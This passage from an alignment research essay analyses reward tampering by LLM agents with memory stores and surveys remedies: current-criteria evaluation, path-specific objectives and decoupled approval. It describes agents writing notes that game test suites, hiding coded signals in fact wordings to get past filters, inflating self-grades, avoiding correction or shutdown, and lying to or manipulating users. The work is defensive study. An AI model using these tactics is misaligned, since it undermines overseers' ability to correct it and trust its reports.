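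Swapping notes during the comparison helps only if different checkpoints exchange them. Suppose checkpoint X always writes the gaming note and checkpoint Y writes nothing. If X's runs exchange notes only with each other, X still beats Y, 0.89 to 0.50. If X and Y exchange notes, X loses, 0.49 to 0.90, so the developer rejects it. But a checkpoint that always wrote the factual note would also lose if it exchanged notes with Y, 0.49 to 0.70.

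## Current-reward-function evaluation: judging the future by today's criteria

Cutting credit, substituting memories and swapping notes all deal with notes that change what the reader does. But a memory store can also hold the standard that a grader applies to later work, such as a profile of the user's preferences, a rubric, or grades for past solutions. If the grader of session 2 reads that file, a note can raise the score without changing the work at all. A line saying that this user accepts hard-coded answers would do it. The influence diagram gains a path,

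note → stored criteria → measured score,

that bypasses session 2's actions. Research on reward tampering suggests closing this path by scoring later sessions with the criteria that were in force when the system wrote the note. Unlike the earlier designs, this leaves the reward for factual notes in place.

### Stored grades that mislead

Stored grades can distort an agent's behaviour even if nobody trains its weights. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save each task with their answer and a grade, then look up similar tasks later. No answer key is available in ordinary use, so the model grades itself. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 31 percent of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 41 percent and GPT-5.4-mini 54 percent.

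The main test used BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions that the agent answers by writing database queries. For each question, the agent sees the four most similar past cases with their grades. It got 32 percent of questions wrong when none of the four cases contained a wrong answer graded as correct, and 61 percent wrong when all four did. The same pattern appeared at each of BIRD's three difficulty levels.

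To correct the grades, Asadolahi and colleagues flagged a stored query if it failed to run properly, returned nothing useful, or filtered on a name that didn't appear in the question. These checks need no answer key, and 90 percent of the queries they flagged were wrong.

| Memory | Accuracy on BIRD (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 52.4 |
| Self-graded | 54.0 |
| Self-graded, with flagged grades lowered | 56.9 |

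The two agents with memory differed only in their stored grades, so this is good evidence that inflated grades do harm. Regrading with a stronger model helped much less. On the factual questions, GPT-5.4 raised the correlation between stored grades and correctness from 0.22 to 0.32, while a checker that looked up evidence raised it to 0.81. GPT-5.4 tended to repeat the original grader's mistakes.

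Asadolahi and colleagues also argue that the errors compound, because a wrong case that passes leads to more wrong answers, some of which pass too. Let p be the share of trusted cases that are wrong. By their measurements, the agent errs with probability e = 0.32 + 0.38p, and the grader passes 76 percent of wrong answers and 90 percent of right ones. A newly trusted case is then wrong with probability

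0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e)).

This equals p when p is 0.45, close to the observed 0.42. Without feedback from memory, e would stay at 0.32 and the share would be only 0.28. But the match is weaker evidence of feedback than it looks, because the agent with no memory erred on 47.6 percent of questions, and that error rate gives 0.43 in the same formula. A lenient grader would therefore fill the store with about as many bad cases even if the agent never read them.

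No training took place, so these agents had no incentive to inflate their grades. A trainer would create that incentive by computing the writer's reward from criteria in the store.

### Changing one subscript

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls the remedy current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. The paper credits it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that computes their reward.

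Let S_t be the state of the world at time t, θ_t the criteria in force at that time, and R(S; θ) the reward that state S earns under criteria θ. An ordinary agent choosing an action at time k maximizes

sum over t from k+1 to m of R(S_t; θ_t),

where m is the last step. It can raise this sum either by improving the states or by changing the later criteria. The modified agent maximizes

sum over t from k+1 to m of R(S_t; θ_k).

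The agent's choice at time k cannot alter θ_k, because θ_k was already in force before the agent chose. The criteria may still change afterwards, and the agent then uses the new ones for its next choice. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves the related result that an agent that evaluates changes to itself by its present utility function will not choose to replace that function.

### Rocks and diamonds

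Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds. The agent's reward is

θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area),

where each θ is +1 or −1. The initial values are wrong and reward rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects them. The agent can also flip either value itself by stepping on another square.

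| Agent | Effect on the criteria | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sets both values to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses current criteria, considers that they may change | Avoids the user and flips nothing | Rocks |
| Uses current criteria, ignores that they may change | Neither avoids the user nor flips anything | Diamonds |

The considering agent foresees that after a correction it would collect diamonds, which its present criteria penalize, so it avoids the user. The ignoring agent plans as if its present criteria would govern all its later choices. A correction makes no difference to that plan, so the agent has no reason to avoid one. It sets off to collect rocks, passes the user, who corrects it, and collects diamonds from then on.

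This good result depends on where the user stands, because an agent indifferent to correction won't seek it out either. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls the considering type "realistic" and the ignoring type "ignorant", but points out that an ignoring agent could know its criteria may change and still plan as if they won't.

The training algorithm may determine which type of agent a developer gets. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may naturally produce considering agents, while Q-learning, which learns from the best action available next, may produce ignoring ones.

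### A correction to a user's profile

This work did not involve memory stores, so applying it to notes is an inference. Suppose a user's profile lists a preference for long explanations, and in session 1 the user asks for short ones from now on. The writer can leave the profile unchanged, record the correction, or write that the user accepts anything. In session 2, the model follows whichever profile it reads, and a grader compares its answer with a profile.

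An answer scores 0.80 if its length matches the grader's profile and 0.40 if it doesn't. If the model reads in session 2 that the user accepts anything, it gives a careless answer worth 0.50, but a grader who reads the same entry gives any answer 1.00. Changing the profile carries a penalty of 0.01.

| Change to the profile | Grader reads the newest profile | Only the grader reads the old profile | Grader and session 2 read the old profile | Grader reads a trusted writer's profile | Real value |
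|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Records the correction | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| "Accepts anything" | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Scoring by the newest profile rewards the writer for the false entry. Giving the old profile only to the grader removes that reward, but it also penalizes the writer for recording what the user asked for, much as the considering agent avoids the user. A policy gradient would impose this penalty by default, because it uses the results of what session 2 actually did.

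For the ignoring version, the trainer has to give session 2 the old profile as well. This holds one part of the state fixed, an idea that path-specific objectives generalize. The writer then gains nothing from the false entry, but the 0.01 penalty still makes it better to leave the correction out.

A small bonus could fix this. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, designs goals for agents that should accept changes to their goals without either resisting or provoking them. The agent can refuse any change at no cost, so it has no use for more elaborate ways of preventing one. Its reward for an action is

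(long-run value of the action if the agent refuses changes) + (δ if it accepts them),

where δ is a small positive number. Accepting therefore always beats refusing by δ. In a gridworld with a shutdown signal, agents trained on this reward usually behaved as intended, while agents trained in several other ways almost never did. Language models instructed to pursue such a goal also made far fewer attempts to avoid shutdown.

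For the profile, the trainer could give the old version to both the grader and session 2, and add 0.02 if the writer records whatever the user requests. Recording the correction would then earn 0.81, more than the 0.80 for leaving it out. The bonus should also apply when the user requests nothing and the writer leaves the profile alone, or training will reward the system for provoking corrections. The trainer also needs to distinguish real requests from invented ones.

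### Criteria the system did not influence

Everitt and colleagues describe two other designs, both of which let an agent plan for corrections. One uses a counterfactual reward function, the criteria that would have existed if a safe, fixed policy had chosen the actions. In the gridworld, that policy might walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have made the reward favour diamonds, so it collects diamonds from the start. As with the erasure events of the counterfactual oracle, the reward depends on a world that the agent's choice does not affect.

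In the profile example, the safe policy could be a trusted writer that copies down the user's own statements. The grader reads this writer's profile, while session 2 reads the system's. Under this arrangement, recording the correction returns 0.79, recording the false entry returns 0.49 and changing nothing returns 0.40, which is the same order as their real value. This is the only arrangement in the table that rewards the writer for getting the profile right without a separate bonus.

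It is hard to choose which version of session 1 the trusted writer should read. If it reads the real one, the system can still influence the criteria by influencing what the user says. If it reads a version in which a safe policy did the work, it may miss a genuine complaint about something only the real system did. Everitt and colleagues note a similar problem, which is that the agent may ignore a real update that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

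The other design, direct learning, treats the intended criteria as an unknown fact and whatever the user says or does as evidence about it. In the gridworld, an agent that knows the user's correction is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible. The agent gains nothing by forging evidence, provided it knows which evidence it forged. Suppose a system starts with a 50 percent probability that the user accepts hard-coded answers. If the user is nine times as likely to say so when it is true as when it is false, hearing the user say it raises the probability to 90 percent. If the system wrote the statement itself, and would have done so whether or not it was true, the probability stays at 50 percent. But a system that mistakes its own statement for the user's will still raise the probability to 90 percent.

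So the method depends heavily on its assumptions about where evidence comes from. The designer has to supply these assumptions, because the system never observes the intended reward and so can't learn them from experience. Both designs also leave the agent with an incentive to find out more about what the user wants. That is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues warn that it could lead an agent to interrogate people.

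### Private, uninformative, state-based

Everitt and colleagues show that an ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its criteria if the criteria are private and state-based. If they are also uninformative, a considering agent's only possible incentive is to preserve them. Stored criteria can violate all three conditions.

Criteria are private if they affect the world only by guiding the agent's own choices. This condition is the first to fail, because a frozen reader is part of the writer's world, and a profile in the reader's input changes what the reader does. The BIRD agent is a measured example: it retrieved cases by similarity alone, so inflated grades could do harm only by changing how the model used the cases it saw. Users can also open a stored profile, and what they read may affect what they ask for next.

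Giving session 2 the old criteria restores privacy between writer and reader during training. Hiding preferences from the reader altogether would also restore it, but Hu and colleagues' results suggest that this would make personalized assistants much worse. In either case, the trainer has to separate criteria from other notes, which is hard when a single line contains both. For example, "the suite checks only ten cases" describes the standard but also reveals how to cheat.

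Criteria are uninformative if an agent can learn nothing from them about how the world will behave. A user's instruction to test everything on Windows is informative, because it probably means that the customers use Windows. A considering agent could therefore have a reason to write something wrong in the profile, just to learn from the user's correction. The ignoring agent has no such reason, because it plans as if it will never see the later criteria.

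Criteria are state-based if the reward for a result doesn't depend on what the criteria are when the result occurs. A natural rubric item, "follow the user's saved preferences", breaks this condition. Even if the trainer grades with the old rubric, the grader has to check that item against the new profile, so the writer can again earn reward by changing the profile.

### When the factual note wins

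In the original four-note example, the test suite stays the same, so the old and new criteria are identical. This design therefore has no effect, and the gaming note still scores higher than the factual one.

Suppose instead that the store contains a rubric, and that the gaming and code notes increase reward only by altering it. The gaming note adds that hard-coded answers are acceptable, and the code note adds a phrase that the grader has learned to reward. Either way, session 2 follows the altered rubric and hard-codes its answers, which would score 0.40 under the original rubric.

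| Note | New rubric | Only the grader reads the old rubric | Grader and session 2 read the old rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Factual | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gaming | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Code | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

The factual note now has the highest return whether or not session 2 sees the new rubric. It keeps its reward because the trainer holds only the rubric fixed and lets the rest of the store change.

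The design doesn't help if the same notes raise the score by influencing the grader or the user. In session 2, the model might copy the code phrase into a comment in the finished program, where the grader will read it whichever rubric it uses. A note might record that this user gives top ratings to confident summaries. If the score is the user's rating, the trainer has no old version to use, because nobody can keep a copy of the user from before session 1.

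Everitt and colleagues treat some of these cases as a separate problem, tampering with the reward function's input. In another version of their gridworld, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the old criteria count the fake diamonds too. The researchers suggest computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations, but this works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. Their analysis also leaves aside ordinary flaws in the criteria, which the original gaming note exploits.

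### Users whose preferences change

Holding criteria fixed is also questionable when they describe a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) classes this design among those that serve a user's initial preferences, and shows that it can entrench them. In one example, a user starts out wanting conspiracy theories. A system that serves this preference will keep supplying them, and will try to revive the user's interest if it fades.

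Such a system can also change people while giving them what they originally wanted. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the system encourages him to become one. He then hates being a poet, but the system keeps encouraging him because his original preferences still determine the reward.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. One of them, much like a counterfactual reward function, uses the preferences people would have developed without the system. They find that each objective either risks undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy. The problem is probably mild for a coding assistant, since the trainer can update the profile between sessions and little depends on whether answers are long or short. It matters more for a therapy chatbot, where updating may not help because a user the system has already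 influenced may restate the preference it gave them.

### Screening what an agent learns from

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies current criteria to choosing which experiences an agent should learn from. When an experience brings a reward that differs noticeably from the agent's prediction, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It simulates both and scores them with a frozen version of the agent's current reward model and value estimates. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

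If the frozen evaluator is never off by more than ε, the agent can't accept an experience that lowers the copy's true return by more than 2ε, because each of the two scores it compares can be off by ε.

The method worked in four gridworlds, including a version of rocks and diamonds, and in three simulated robot tasks. Ordinary learners exploited a flaw in the reward, while those using the method performed about as well as learners trained on the true reward. Comparing the agent before and after a single training step was unreliable, because by the time its behaviour changed, its own estimates already favoured the exploit. The temporary copies therefore train for much longer, typically 5,000 steps in the gridworlds, and training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training.

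A simpler method, which freezes the reward model after some initial training and does no screening, did nearly as well. It matched the learners trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but failed badly in a gridworld where the frozen model had not captured the true reward. Both methods need initial data without exploits. In one gridworld, Opryshko and colleagues left out the initial training, and the screened agent did no better than an ordinary one.

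A developer could screen notes in the same way, by running later sessions with and without a proposed change to the store and scoring both under the current criteria. The screen would reject a gaming note that alters the rubric, because it would lower the score from 0.50 to 0.40. The factual note would pass, raising the score to 0.70. But the user's request for short answers would fail, because it lowers the score under the old profile from 0.80 to 0.40. Such requests would need to bypass the screen. The original gaming note would pass, because it raises the score on an unchanged test suite from 0.50 to 0.90.

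## Path-specific objectives: counting only permitted routes to reward

Keeping the old rubric while letting the rest of the memory store change is one case of a more general method. A designer identifies the routes by which an action can affect the score, decides which are acceptable, and trains the system only on effects through those routes. This could preserve the reward for a factual note and remove it for a gaming note even when the scoring criteria stay the same, as long as the two notes affect later sessions by different routes.

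### Ignoring one channel

An early version comes from Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which formalizes an idea of Chris Olah's. Let A be the agent's action, C the outcome, U(C) its utility, and B something the agent should not try to influence, such as the program that computes its reward. The agent chooses a probability distribution d over actions and compares it with each alternative d′ using

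v(d, d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

The symbol ~ means "drawn from", and do(A) means setting A rather than observing it. The formula splits one action into A, which determines B, and A′, which determines everything else. The distribution d is optimal if no alternative d′ gives a higher value while B still responds to d. Demski's account of stop-gradients uses the same kind of condition.

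Taylor's example is an agent with a shutdown button and four possible actions:

| Action | Is the button pressed? | Utility if pressed | Utility if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | No | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes, by a human | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button and earns 9. An agent that ignores its effect on the button can't settle on any single action. If it always shuts down, nobody presses the button, so it would do better to make paperclips. If it always makes paperclips, a human presses the button, so it would do better to shut down. It therefore has to mix the two actions. When the probability of a press is p, shutting down is worth 10p and making paperclips is worth 10(1 − p). These are equal at p = 1/2, so the agent does each half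 the time.

As intended, this agent neither presses the button nor destroys it. But it shuts down only when nobody has pressed the button and makes paperclips only when somebody will press it, so it always earns 0. Under the objective, the same behaviour scores 5.

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests drawing B from a separate, fixed distribution, which removes the need for a self-consistent mixture. A comment on the note points out that a poorly chosen distribution can make the agent confidently wrong. If the assumed behaviour would never lead anyone to press the button, the agent has no reason to check whether someone has pressed it.

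Another comment describes a way to exploit the scheme. The agent enters a lottery and arranges for the button to be pressed unless it wins, so if the button stays unpressed, the agent has won. The trick works if the calculation uses only cases where the button *happens* to be unpressed. It doesn't work on Taylor's calculation, which *sets* the button to unpressed.

A trainer could make the same mistake with memory by counting only the later sessions that start with an empty store. The writer could then leave a note whenever session 1 went badly, which would drop the worst cases from its average reward. To prevent this, the trainer has to empty the store rather than select the runs in which it was already empty.

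### Robust and delicate state

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt extended the idea to many steps in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They divide the state of the world into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. A state is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easily harmed by deliberate influence. A person's political views are an example, since ranking them for a machine to promote may itself be unethical. Other states are hard to reward because nobody can describe the goal precisely, the law forbids influencing them, or the state itself computes the reward.

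The objective uses a definition by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A path-specific effect compares an action a with a default action ā, but lets the difference travel only along chosen arrows of the causal diagram. Every other arrow carries whatever it would have carried under ā. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt remove the arrows by which the agent's actions reach Z, directly or through S, and show that the resulting objective is, apart from a constant,

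the expected return if the agent takes action a but Z has the values it would have had under ā.

The constant is the expected return of the default action, which doesn't depend on *a*. With the arrows removed, no path leads from the action through Z to a reward, so the agent has no control incentive over Z.

Holtman gives an example in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *counterfactual control incentives* (2021). A recommender lines up five posts for a user who leaves at the first one they don't click on. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on the first panda post with probability only 0.4, but after reading it they click on every panda post that follows. Five cat posts bring 0.97 clicks on average and five panda posts bring 2.0, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. A path-specific recommender calculates the clicks as if the user's opinion of pandas never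 changed. Under that assumption the panda posts bring only 0.66 clicks on average, so it shows cats.

### Setting the default

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to set the delicate state. They did not discuss memory stores, so the last column is an inference.

| Default | Value given to the delicate state | When it works | Version for a memory store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | What it would be if a trusted policy had acted | The designer can simulate the whole system | Notes that a trusted writer would have left |
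| State rule | What a rule predicts from its previous value | The designer knows how the state normally changes | The old notes, minus any that have expired |
| Fixed state | Its value at the time of the decision | The state changes little | The store as it was before session 1 |

Whichever method the designer uses, the default must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. For example, if the trusted writer could read the system's note, reward could again flow through that note. Several earlier designs fit this scheme. Current-reward-function evaluation uses a fixed state, while context swapping and decoupled approval are versions of the default policy.

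A fixed state can entrench earlier influence, as Carroll and colleagues found with users' initial preferences. If an earlier session left a note about how to game the reward, a fixed memory store will contain that note in every later evaluation.

Experiments alone generally can't reveal a path-specific effect over more than one step. Suppose the assistant's bug fix in session 1 changes the project. The changed project affects the score of session 3 directly, which is a permitted route. It also affects what session 2 writes in the store, which then affects the same score through a forbidden route. Calculating the path-specific effect requires the real project on the first route and the default project on the second, but no single run contains both.

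A simulator can supply the missing combination if its designer makes an assumption about how chance events in the two versions are related. For a coding assistant in a test environment, the trainer could run the sessions once with default notes, save the memory store at the end of each session, and load the saved stores into a second run with the real project. Path-specific training is therefore better suited to memory than to a user's beliefs, which nobody can save or reset. The method can't be used for sessions with real users, because they can't have the same conversation twice.

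### Barging

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt first tried the objective on a small invented problem in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Agent | Behaviour | Return | Return if barging cost 11 |
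|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long path, or the short one after barging by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent evaluates each action as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by barging. The penalty of 11 appears only in the last column and was not used in training. A designer could add the penalty to the reward in a case this simple, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows what penalty to write.

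If the agent barges into the person by accident, or the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It has no reason to change the person's position, but it responds to the position it finds. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, contrasts this with impact measures, which penalize an agent for moving part of the world away from a baseline. An agent with such a penalty tries *not to influence* the state, and may even stop a user from developing new interests, whereas a path-specific agent *doesn't try to influence* it. An impact measure applied to memory would penalize the assistant for writing the factual note, because the note changes the store, and could reward the assistant for discouraging the user from editing the store.

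The same responsiveness is less desirable when the store contains a gaming note, because the reader still learns to follow it. Unlike taking a path that is already clear, hard-coding the answers to a test suite does harm, no matter who wrote the note.

### Preference drift in a recommender

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt ran a larger test on the news recommender in which Krueger and colleagues had found that context swapping didn't work. They treated users' interests as delicate and how often users visited as robust, since it seems fair to earn loyalty with good recommendations.

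Each recommender still learned from ordinary clicks, but the trainer now chose which recommenders to copy by scoring them on users whose interests were set to a default. For the fixed state, the default was the users' starting interests. For the default policy, it was the interests users would have developed if they had seen random articles. For the state rule, it was the interests users would have if their favourite topic became slightly more of a favourite at every step.

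Over 100 random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary copying, and the default policy did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same. The change in who visited also stayed about the same, as intended. No version added more than 15 percent to training time.

Context swapping ended with more drift than the path-specific versions, despite its early advantage. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that moving recommenders between audiences slows their learning, so they initially influence users less. It also keeps them from overfitting to one audience, so they later become more accurate and therefore show people more of what they already like. A path-specific default also avoids the growing differences between audiences, because it restarts from the current state at every decision.

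Removing the incentive didn't stop the drift, though. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a recommender that chose at random changed their interests somewhat.

### When the whole store is delicate

The most cautious way to apply this to memory is to treat the entire store as delicate, with an empty store as the default. The trainer scores session 2 with the empty store when rewarding the writer, and with the real store when rewarding the reader. The reader therefore practises with real notes, which it couldn't do if it always trained on an empty store.

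The writer's result is the same as with the counterfactual oracle. Every written note returns 0.49, and the empty note returns 0.50. If writing carried no penalty, the writer would be indifferent among all four notes.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, found the same problem in two small games in which a signaller moves and a second player responds. In the first, the signaller is strong 90 percent of the time and weak otherwise, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. The opponent attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller prefers to retreat but wants even more to avoid an attack, so an ordinary learner always defends, which deceives the opponent. Calculated from the payoffs, this raises its average return only from 2.8 to 2.9. When the researchers removed the route to reward through the opponent's decision, the signaller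 learned to defend when strong and retreat when weak.

In the second game, the signaller earns reward only if the other player makes a useful guess based on its signal. With that route to reward removed, every signal was equally good, so the signaller learned nothing. Writing notes is much more like the second game, because a note is useful only through its reader.

Sahbane and colleagues also tested a check that rejects a new policy only if it deceives the other player. The check produced the best honest behaviour in both games, but it examined every possible situation, which would be impossible for notes in ordinary language.

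### A store with two fields

A less cautious design divides the store into two fields, one for facts about the project and one for instructions on how to behave. When the trainer computes the writer's reward, session 2 reads the real facts field and a blank instructions field. This treats the facts field as robust state and the instructions field as delicate state.

The table gives the writer's return for each note, with a reader that has learned the code.

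| Note | Ordinary outcome reward | Whole store delicate | Two fields, note in its intended field | Two fields, note placed among the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Factual | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gaming | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Code | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

If every note goes into its intended field, the factual note scores higher than the gaming note, even though the test suite still has the same flaws. Stop-gradients and the counterfactual oracle also remove the gaming note's advantage, but they remove the reward for facts as well.

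The two fields would also help a developer choose between checkpoints. If the developer compared checkpoints with the instructions fields blank, one that always writes the gaming note as an instruction would score 0.49, and one that always writes the factual note would score 0.69. The recommender experiment gives this use some support because it applied the path-specific score at the same kind of selection step.

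The drawback is that the writer earns no reward for useful instructions. "This user wants short answers" is an instruction, and Hu and colleagues found that a user's own preferences provide most of the benefit of a personal memory. The writer would need some other training signal for the field that stores these preferences. Carroll and colleagues classify path-specific objectives as a way of using the preferences that people would have developed without the system. They similarly object that this approach loses the chance for the system to help people improve their preferences.

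### Instructions disguised as facts

Training reinforces whatever content in the facts field gets more reward, so the outcome depends on what the writer can put there. Suppose a filter moves instructions out of that field but misses a gaming note with probability q. The gaming note's return is then 0.49 + 0.40q, which exceeds the factual note's 0.69 only if q is above one half.

That is less generous than it looks, because the four-note example allows only one note per session. A real writer could record the database and add a line about the test suite. If session 2 scores 0.90 with both, the extra line gains 0.20q and loses another 0.01, which is a net gain when q exceeds 0.05. Training would also favour whatever wording the filter misses most often.

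The code note is especially easy to hide because it needs no suspicious sentence. The writer could signal by choosing between two names for the same database. With ten facts that each have two equivalent wordings, the writer could send 1,024 different signals. A program that rewrites all facts in a standard form would remove many such codes, and a frozen reader would never learn them.

Neither remedy affects the gaming note, because the note can be worded as a true statement about the project. A rule against instructions would allow it, and a capable reader could work out for itself that hard-coded answers would pass.

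Armstrong and Gorman describe a more general version of this problem. A game company's algorithm chooses an opponent for each new player. A player who loses to someone with an expensive mace concludes that the mace is the best weapon and buys one. To remove the incentive to mislead, the designer predicts purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed. But the player also learns how to use the mace by watching it, so in the data this knowledge and the opinion always change together. A model can therefore predict purchases equally well from the knowledge alone, in which case holding the opinion fixed makes no difference and the algorithm keeps promoting the mace.

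The researchers who had defined control incentives agreed in a reply that an agent might still influence a variable as a side effect, and said they had added "instrumental" to the name to make this clear. Armstrong and Gorman's side answered that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the agent can learn to act just as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

For a memory store, the trainer can avoid part of this problem by actually running session 2 with the real facts and a blank instructions field. The trainer then observes the effect of this unusual combination instead of having to predict it. But if the reader can infer the missing instruction from the facts, the writer is again rewarded for conveying it.

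Redundancy can also mislead a developer who checks a store for harmful notes. *MemCredit* (2026), which estimates how much each memory entry helps a web agent, points out that if two entries contain the same necessary fact, removing only one may have no effect. A tip for gaming the reward that was copied into both fields would look harmless to someone who blanked one field at a time. *MemCredit* tests each entry alongside varying sets of other entries, which can expose such duplicates. Its aim is the opposite of a path-specific objective's, though, because it measures effects through memory to find entries worth using.

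### Facts about the user

When the score is a user's rating, even accurate facts about users can be dangerous. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot gave therapy-like advice, and some users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. Those users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were of this kind, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

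These models didn't write notes, but a writer rewarded for later ratings would gain by recording that a user is easily persuaded. Such a note is true and contains no instruction, so it would be allowed into the facts field. Williams and colleagues mention a chatbot's memory function as one way feedback could produce harmful behaviour towards a particular user.

Another of their results suggests that when training closes only some routes to reward, a model may learn to use others. In a booking task, the chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them. Both behaviours avoided a bad rating, but the second was harder to detect. Williams and colleagues cite path-specific objectives among the proposed remedies for manipulation,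 but doubt that any of them is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions. They didn't test path-specific training.

### Stability

Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if its unmotivated behaviour is harmless too. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a delicate state stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in exactly the right places but survives clumsy handling. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) therefore distinguishes instrumental control incentives from impact incentives, which also include influence that is only a side effect of pursuing a goal.

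The recommender's audience was unstable, since even random articles changed people's interests. Ward and colleagues also warn that path-specific objectives don't prevent feedback loops such as echo chambers. Self-fulfilling notes can create a similar loop in a memory store.

There is already some evidence that memory stores are unstable. Notes from Tang and colleagues' untrained writer made later work worse, as did the inflated grades of Asadolahi and colleagues' database agents. Training had not rewarded either system for influencing later work. These results don't show that notes will usually do harm.

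A developer can show that a store is unstable by finding one ordinary kind of note that makes later sessions worse. Showing that a store is stable is much harder. The developer could run a long series of sessions with the real store and another with an empty store, then compare the real value of the work, but the result would hold only for the kinds of notes and tasks tested.

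## Decoupled approval: rating a different note from the one that is stored

Several designs that cut the reward path leave the writer with no incentive to write anything. A trainer can supply one by having an overseer rate each note before anyone knows what it leads to. In the four-note example, the overseer gives the factual note 0.20 and the gaming note 0.05, so training on approval favours the factual note. But if the overseer can read the memory store, a stored note can change the ratings. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a training method for agents that can influence their own feedback.

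### Feedback within the agent's reach

In his Alignment Newsletter summary of the method, Rohin Shah describes a personal assistant that occasionally asks its user how satisfied they are, writes the answer to a file, and trains on the file. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward the assistant for rewriting the file.

Asking for approval instead of satisfaction doesn't solve this. Let δ(s, k) be the overseer's honest rating of action k in situation s. The rating takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to pick the action with the highest rating at each step. What reaches the agent, though, is

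δ(s, k) + c(s′),

where s′ is the state of the world when the rating arrives and c(s′) is an offset that the agent may have caused, for instance by pressing a button that adds 10 to its score.

In ordinary approval training, the overseer rates the action the agent has just taken. The agent therefore learns to maximize the honest rating plus the offset its action causes. Suppose a tampering action raises the probability of some corrupted state by D compared with the best action, and the offset in that state is L. The agent will prefer to tamper whenever D × L exceeds the difference between the honest ratings of the two actions, even if the overseer never approves of tampering.

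An overseer could avoid the problem by rating every action before the agent takes it, but the agent would have to wait for a rating at every step. Decoupled approval has much the same effect without the wait.

### One action to take, another to rate

The policy-gradient version, DA-PG, repeats five steps:

1. Observe the situation s.
2. Draw an action a from the policy, and independently draw a second action k from the same policy.
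3. Take action a, which moves the world to a new state s′.
4. Receive the rating of k, which is d = δ(s, k) + c(s′).
5. Move the weights in the direction d × ∇ log π(k | s).

The agent never takes k, and training never directly reinforces a. If a and k were the same action, this would be ordinary approval training.

The offset depends on the new state, which depends on a but not on k. Since the agent draws the two independently, the average update splits into two parts:

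E[d × ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last factor is zero because changes in probabilities sum to zero, as in the MGPO proof. This leaves the update that honest ratings would have given. Under ordinary approval training, the offset depends on the action being reinforced, so the average doesn't split into separate factors.

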